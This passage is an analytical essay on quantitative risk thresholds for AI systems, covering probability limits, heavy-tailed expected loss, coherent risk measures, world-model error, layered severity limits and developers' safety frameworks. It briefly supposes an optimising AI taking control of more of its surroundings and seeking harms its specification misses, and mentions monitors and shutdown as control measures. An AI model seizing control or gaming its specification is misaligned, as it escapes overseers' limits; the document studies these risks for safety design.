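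Irreversibility does affect how the threshold should handle time. If a regulator renews the same limit every year, the total risk keeps growing. To limit the total over an unlimited future, the yearly limits must shrink. If the limit starts at 0.001 and halves every year, the total can never exceed 0.002, but after ten years the yearly limit is about one in a million.

Risk over several periods differs from one-period risk partly because information arrives along the way, as Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) point out in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being in a dangerous state on day 50, and from there a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by day 100. At the start, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. If the system is in the dangerous state on day 50, the probability is 10%, which exceeds the limit. A specification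 should therefore state whether the bound applies only at the start or at every checkpoint. Checkpoints are especially valuable for an unrecoverable event, because on day 50 the operators can still switch the system off.

The weakness of a probability threshold is that the probability is hard to estimate. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction by counting extinctions in test runs. Even for a harmless stand-in event, showing that the probability is below one in ten billion would take about 30 billion runs in which the event never occurs. Engineers reach such small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, a standard method of combining the failure rates of parts. If two independent detectors each miss a dangerous request with probability $10^{-5}$, both miss it with probability $10^{-10}$, and about 300,000 error-free tests of each detector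 are enough to support that estimate. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that disables both detectors, the probability that both miss the request is at least $10^{-6}$, which is ten thousand times the target.

### Expected loss when the tail is heavy

Expected loss is the natural tool for comparing severities. A threshold on the probability of deaths would favour a design that kills 10,000 people with probability 0.0001 over one that kills ten with probability 0.001, although the first design's expected number of deaths is a hundred times as high.

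This comparison requires the expectations to be finite, and they may not be. Suppose the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, so $s$ determines how widely losses vary in scale. The expected loss is then $e^{s^2/2}$, which is 1.6 for $s = 1$, 90 for $s = 3$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for $s = 10$. For someone who is nearly sure that $s = 1$ but gives a one-in-a-million chance to $s = 10$, the expected loss is about $5 \times 10^{15}$, almost all of it from the $s = 10$ case.

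*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) formalizes this kind of reasoning as a theorem. The model has two periods, and future consumption $C$ is uncertain because of climate damage. Weitzman measures how much the uncertainty matters by the expected value of $e^{-\eta Y}$, where $Y = \ln C$ and $\eta$ is the degree of risk aversion. If $Y$ is normal with a known standard deviation, this value is finite. If people have to estimate the standard deviation from $n$ observations, $Y$ follows a Student-t distribution instead, and its tails shrink only as a power of $|Y|$. As consumption approaches zero, $e^{-\eta Y}$ grows exponentially in $|Y|$, faster than the tail shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite $n$.

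A limit on how bad things can get removes the infinity. Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, $D$, and links it to a number $\lambda$ that represents how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation:

$$D = \big[1+(\eta-1)\lambda\big]^{-1/(\eta-1)}.$$

With $\eta = 2$, the minimum is about 1% of current consumption if $\lambda$ is 100, and 0.1% if $\lambda$ is 1,000. The expected value is now finite, but it depends heavily on $\lambda$, which Weitzman hopes to know to within a factor of ten at best. Weitzman concludes that the only legitimate way to avoid this problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits total damage.

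Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simple version of the argument. If the probability density of very low consumption $c$ behaves like $c^k$ and the loss of wellbeing grows like $c^{1-\alpha}$, the expected loss is finite exactly when $k + 2 > \alpha$. It is finite for $k = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2.5$, and infinite for $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 3.5$, although both distributions have fat tails. Nordhaus also objects to any function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad, because a society that accepted it would pay \$10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the probability of impact, even $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

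In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answers that his core ideas don't depend on the particular mathematics. Small changes to the assumed damage at high temperatures can greatly change the recommended policy, which he takes as evidence that standard cost-benefit results are not robust. He adds that Nordhaus's own models use the same kind of utility function that Nordhaus criticises.

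Both economists seem to agree that expected loss is usable if total harm has a defensible limit. Deaths among people alive today have such a limit, about 8 billion. The expected loss may still depend mostly on where the limit is set. Suppose a loss of at least 1,000 has probability 0.0001, and the probability of larger losses falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{x}$. Raising the limit from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ then raises the expected harm above 1,000 from about 630 to 6,300. If the probability falls in proportion to $1/x^2$ instead, the same change makes almost no difference. A developer can check any world model for this problem by raising the limit and seeing whether the expected harm stops changing. Nordhaus suggests a similar test for building codes, in which planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes and see whether the recommended distance from the fault stops changing.

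Expected loss can help compare options even when none of them meets a limit on expected loss. Nordhaus notes that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are irrelevant to the choice of policy, even if they make the expected loss infinite. Similarly, two AI designs might share the same worst disasters and differ only in smaller ones. The expected difference in their losses could then be finite and useful for choosing between them, even though neither design would meet any limit on total expected loss.

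### Tail averages and coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For harm, they amount to the following:

- If one system does at least as much harm as another in every run, its measured risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain harm of $c$ to every run raises the risk by $c$.
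- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

Subadditivity matters most to a regulator who assesses developers one at a time. The tail average and the expected loss are subadditive, but the quantile isn't. For example, if two independent systems each cause a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.009 and otherwise no harm, the 99% quantile of each is 0. The probability that at least one of them causes a loss is about 1.8%, so the 99% quantile of their total is 1,000. The tail average at that level is 900 for each system and about 1,008 for their total, which is less than the sum of 1,800.

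Probability thresholds on amounts of harm can fail in the same way. If two systems each always cause a loss of 600, each has zero probability of reaching 1,000, but their combined loss is always 1,200. Thresholds on a single event, such as extinction, don't have this problem if the event can happen only when at least one system causes it by itself.

The paper *Subadditivity re–examined* defends the quantile. It finds that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. This supports using the quantile for ordinary trading portfolios, but much less so for catastrophes. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^a$. For two independent losses of this kind, an extreme quantile of the total is about $2^{1/a}$ times the quantile of one, which is 1.4 times when $a = 2$ and four times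 when $a = 0.5$. Subadditivity allows at most double, so it fails when $a$ falls below 1, where the expected loss is also infinite. It also fails without heavy tails in the example of two systems above, because each system's loss is slightly too rare to affect its own quantile.

Doubling every loss may also make things more than twice as bad, if society can recover from one disaster but not from one twice the size. A limit on the average of $L^2$, of the sort that Armstrong and Brigo's argument suggests, would reflect this. But the average of $L^2$ isn't a coherent risk measure, because doubling every loss quadruples it.

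A tail average works best for harms that are worse than everyday incidents but still recoverable, such as long power cuts or large financial losses. These harms are rare enough for an ordinary average to hide them, but common enough to appear in data and limited enough in size that one extreme guess doesn't determine the answer.

### Does a specification have to be fully satisfiable?

Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising. This might seem to rule out expected-cost bounds, because expected harm generally has no upper limit.

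But once a system meets a yes-or-no limit on expected harm, reducing the harm further doesn't improve its result. The 100-day chain has an expected harm of 10.99, so it meets a limit of 11 just as well as it would if that harm were 5.

Open-ended minimisation is different, although it meets the formal definition of a specification, since the function $1/(1+\mathbb{E}[L])$ always lies between 0 and 1. The function equals 0.083 for the chain and reaches 1 only when expected harm is zero, which no system with any risk can achieve. An optimiser would therefore always have a reason to reduce harm further, perhaps by taking control of more and more of its surroundings to prevent accidents. Maximising the probability of avoiding a catastrophe has the same defect, because that probability is also bounded by 1 but a system at 0.999999 can still improve.

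So a bounded scale isn't enough to relieve the pressure to keep minimising; the target also has to be reachable. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues say only that boundedness makes complete satisfaction conceivable. Their argument against open-ended minimisation is good, but it gives no reason to prefer limiting a probability over limiting an expectation. The one exception is when the expected loss is infinite under every policy, because then no finite limit on it can be met.

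The argument also covers only the safety specification. A system that maximises profit subject to that specification still has a strong incentive to search for harm that the specification doesn't count. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when it applies to a system with strong planning abilities. Replacing the profit goal with a reachable target would reduce this incentive, but it would also make the system less useful, which many developers would probably not accept.

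### When the world model is wrong

With an error probability of 0.0001 per step, the world model fails at some point in 100 steps with a probability of about 0.00995. If $M$ is the greatest harm that could happen in reality, the guarantees become

$$P_{\text{real}} \le P_{\text{model}} + 0.00995, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[L] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[L] + 0.00995\,M.$$

$M$ has to come from outside the model, because a mistaken model may not include the worst case. With $M = 10^{10}$, the guarantees for the 100-day chain change as follows.

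| Quantity | In the model | Guaranteed after allowing for model error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.0010 | 0.011 |
| 99% quantile | 4 | about 10,000 |
| Expected harm | 10.99 | about 100 million |
| 99% tail average | 1,004 | about 9.95 billion |

The error affects the expectation and the tail average most because it is multiplied by $M$. The effect is larger for the tail average, which also divides by the small share of outcomes it covers. The probability threshold is affected least, but when $p$ is small, the error makes up most of the guaranteed probability. Improving the proved probability from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ only lowers the guaranteed probability from 1.005% to 0.995%.

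These are worst cases, and most modelling errors would do no harm. But errors are more likely in situations nobody has seen before, which is also where a catastrophe would probably begin.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. The world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the verifier has to check the bound against all of them. A monitor can watch for signs that the model is failing and hand control to a backup system. Operators can also deploy a system for a short period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. At the same error rate, the chance of a model failure in ten steps is 0.1%. But ten such periods add up to about 1%, so shorter periods help only if people find and correct errors in between.

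### Limits at several severities

A layered specification sets a separate probability limit at each of several levels of harm. For example:

$$P(L \ge 10^3) \le 10^{-4}, \quad P(L \ge 10^6) \le 10^{-7}, \quad P(L \ge 10^9) \le 10^{-10}.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications that combine several inequalities on reachability probabilities, so this specification fits their framework. The 100-day chain fails the first limit by a factor of ten. It would pass if the daily probability of catastrophe fell to one in a million. It passes the other two limits only because the model includes no event that bad, though one could still happen in reality.

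The layers also limit expected harm if $L$ has a maximum. Suppose the maximum is $10^{10}$. Expected harm is largest when the distribution puts as much probability as the layers allow just below each higher level and at the maximum. Losses just under $10^6$ then have probability just under $10^{-4}$ and add about 100 to expected harm. Losses just under $10^9$ add about another 100, and losses of $10^{10}$ add 1, for a total of about 201.

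| Levels with a limit | Most that losses of $10^3$ or more can add to expected harm |
|---|---|
| $10^3$ only | 1,000,000 |
| $10^3$ and $10^6$ | 1,100 |
| $10^3$, $10^6$ and $10^9$ | 201 |
| Every power of ten from $10^3$ to $10^9$ | 6.4 |

The limits in the last row follow the same rule as the three original levels, $0.1/x$ for a loss of at least $x$. Most of the 201 therefore comes from the wide gaps between levels. More levels close those gaps, but each level requires its own evidence.

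The three layers don't restrict losses below 1,000. An ordinary expected-cost bound can restrict them if it counts each run's harm only up to 1,000, so that a rare disaster can't dominate the average. Limiting this capped average to 10, together with the three layers, keeps total expected harm below about 211.

The rule $0.1/x$ lowers the permitted probability a thousandfold when severity increases a thousandfold. It is also the borderline case for heavy tails. If the limit applied at every level and $L$ had no maximum, a distribution that reached the limit everywhere would have an infinite expected loss. With a maximum, the expected loss would grow very slowly, by about 0.23 for each tenfold increase in that maximum. A limit proportional to $1/x^2$ gives a finite expected loss without any cap and is stricter about the largest disasters.

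Mathematically, one limit on a tail average would be stricter than all three layers together. If the average loss in the worst 0.01% of runs must be slightly below 1,000, the version of Markov's inequality for tail averages implies that the probability of a loss of at least $x$ is below $0.1/x$ for every $x$ from 1,000 upwards. The policy therefore meets all three limits. Losses of 1,000 or more can add at most 0.1 to expected harm, compared with 201 under the layers.

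The layers are still the better choice for catastrophes, mainly because of model error. Suppose the world model has a one-in-a-million total chance of failing. This hardly affects the first limit, at $10^{-4}$, but the model no longer supports the limits at $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-10}$, which clearly need some other kind of evidence. With $M = 10^{10}$, the same error raises the guaranteed tail average by 100 million, so a limit of 1,000 can no longer be guaranteed. The layers also require only a judgement about whether a disaster belongs above or below a given level, whereas the tail average depends on exactly how bad the worst disasters are.

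To keep model error over 100 steps below $10^{-10}$, the error per step would have to be at most $10^{-12}$. No model that includes human behaviour is likely to be that accurate. The case for the highest layer therefore has to rest mainly on physical limits on what the system can do, such as a lack of access to the equipment a disaster would require.

A regulator who wants these limits to hold for a whole industry can't apply them unchanged to each developer. As long as harms add up, if ten developers together cause a loss of at least 1,000, at least one of them has caused at least 100. Requiring each to keep $P(L \ge 100)$ at or below $10^{-5}$ therefore guarantees the first limit for the total, however the developers' losses depend on each other.

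### Exceedance curves in older industries

Regulators have used limits like these for decades. They often draw these limits on an F/N diagram, which plots yearly frequency $F$ against the number of deaths $N$. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of limit a societal risk curve. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators more often define fatality thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity than with a single pair.

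According to a 2020 survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-11}$ per year across industries and countries. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated $10^{-4}$ as unacceptable and $10^{-6}$ as acceptable. The Swiss environment office's figures for fixed installations and tunnels were $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-11}$. Scope may explain part of the difference, since a limit for a single tunnel has to be stricter than a limit for a country's entire traffic.

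By these standards, the layered example is lax. If $L$ counts deaths and the horizon is 100 days, its first limit of $10^{-4}$ comes to about $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$ per year. That is more than three times the level that the British commission considered unacceptable, and 365 times the most lenient acceptable level in the survey. To match the survey's level, the first limit would have to be about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per 100 days.

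How strict a limit is depends on its unit of exposure as well as its number. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to $10^{-9}$ per flight-hour. This allows a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year an average of up to 0.01 such failures a year. Likewise, a limit per conversation or per copy of an AI model allows more total risk as the model is used more. A yearly limit for the whole deployment avoids this.

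Regulators also have to choose between separate limits for each cause of harm and one limit for the total. For rocket launches, the United States used to set a limit of $30 \times 10^{-6}$ each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of $10^{-4}$, roughly the sum of the three. This simplified licensing, but it lets an operator offset more of one danger with less of another.

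Many industries add a rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Above a fixed upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, the operator must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, usually down to a second, much lower limit. The rule stops developers from treating the permitted probability as an allowance. Critics object that it is vague and can hold back innovation.

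### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked how far such thresholds could work for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They argue that setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and that using the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons helps a company spend its safety budget consistently.

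The main objection to a strict threshold is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. A strict threshold also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require companies to have different assessors judge separate steps towards a disaster. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the added risk during planning and another during the acquisition of materials, so that no single person controls the final figure.

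For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable. It would then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to serious harm, identify which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold, and test its models for them. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on these tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates. A layered specification could be used to set the tolerable level of risk long before anyone has a world model good enough to verify it.

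The choice of time horizon also matters. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so harm that a model made possible at the start of the period might occur after it ends.

They also discuss whether to limit total risk or only the increase that a new model causes. For existing dangers such as cybercrime, they usually prefer to limit the increase. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

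### What developers had committed to by the end of 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

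None of the twelve stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Several gave only a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI put the figure at more than a hundred deaths or over \$1 billion of damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". On an exceedance curve, OpenAI and xAI specified a point on the severity axis but not the curve's height there.

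Stelling and colleagues' criterion requires the product of severity and probability, which is an expected loss. For catastrophes, it would be more informative to report each severity and its probability separately. An expected loss of 0.1 deaths could mean a hundred deaths with probability 0.001 or a billion deaths with probability $10^{-10}$, and people may well want to treat those risks differently.

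OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards relative to competitors. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its requirements if another developer had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. An absolute limit, such as a layered specification for the whole industry, would not loosen in this way.

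Vague commitments may also be legally safer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to \$1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A court could test a developer's compliance with an exact probability more easily than with a promise to avoid "severe" risks. Developers are therefore unlikely to add the missing probabilities to their voluntary frameworks unless a regulator requires all of them to do so.
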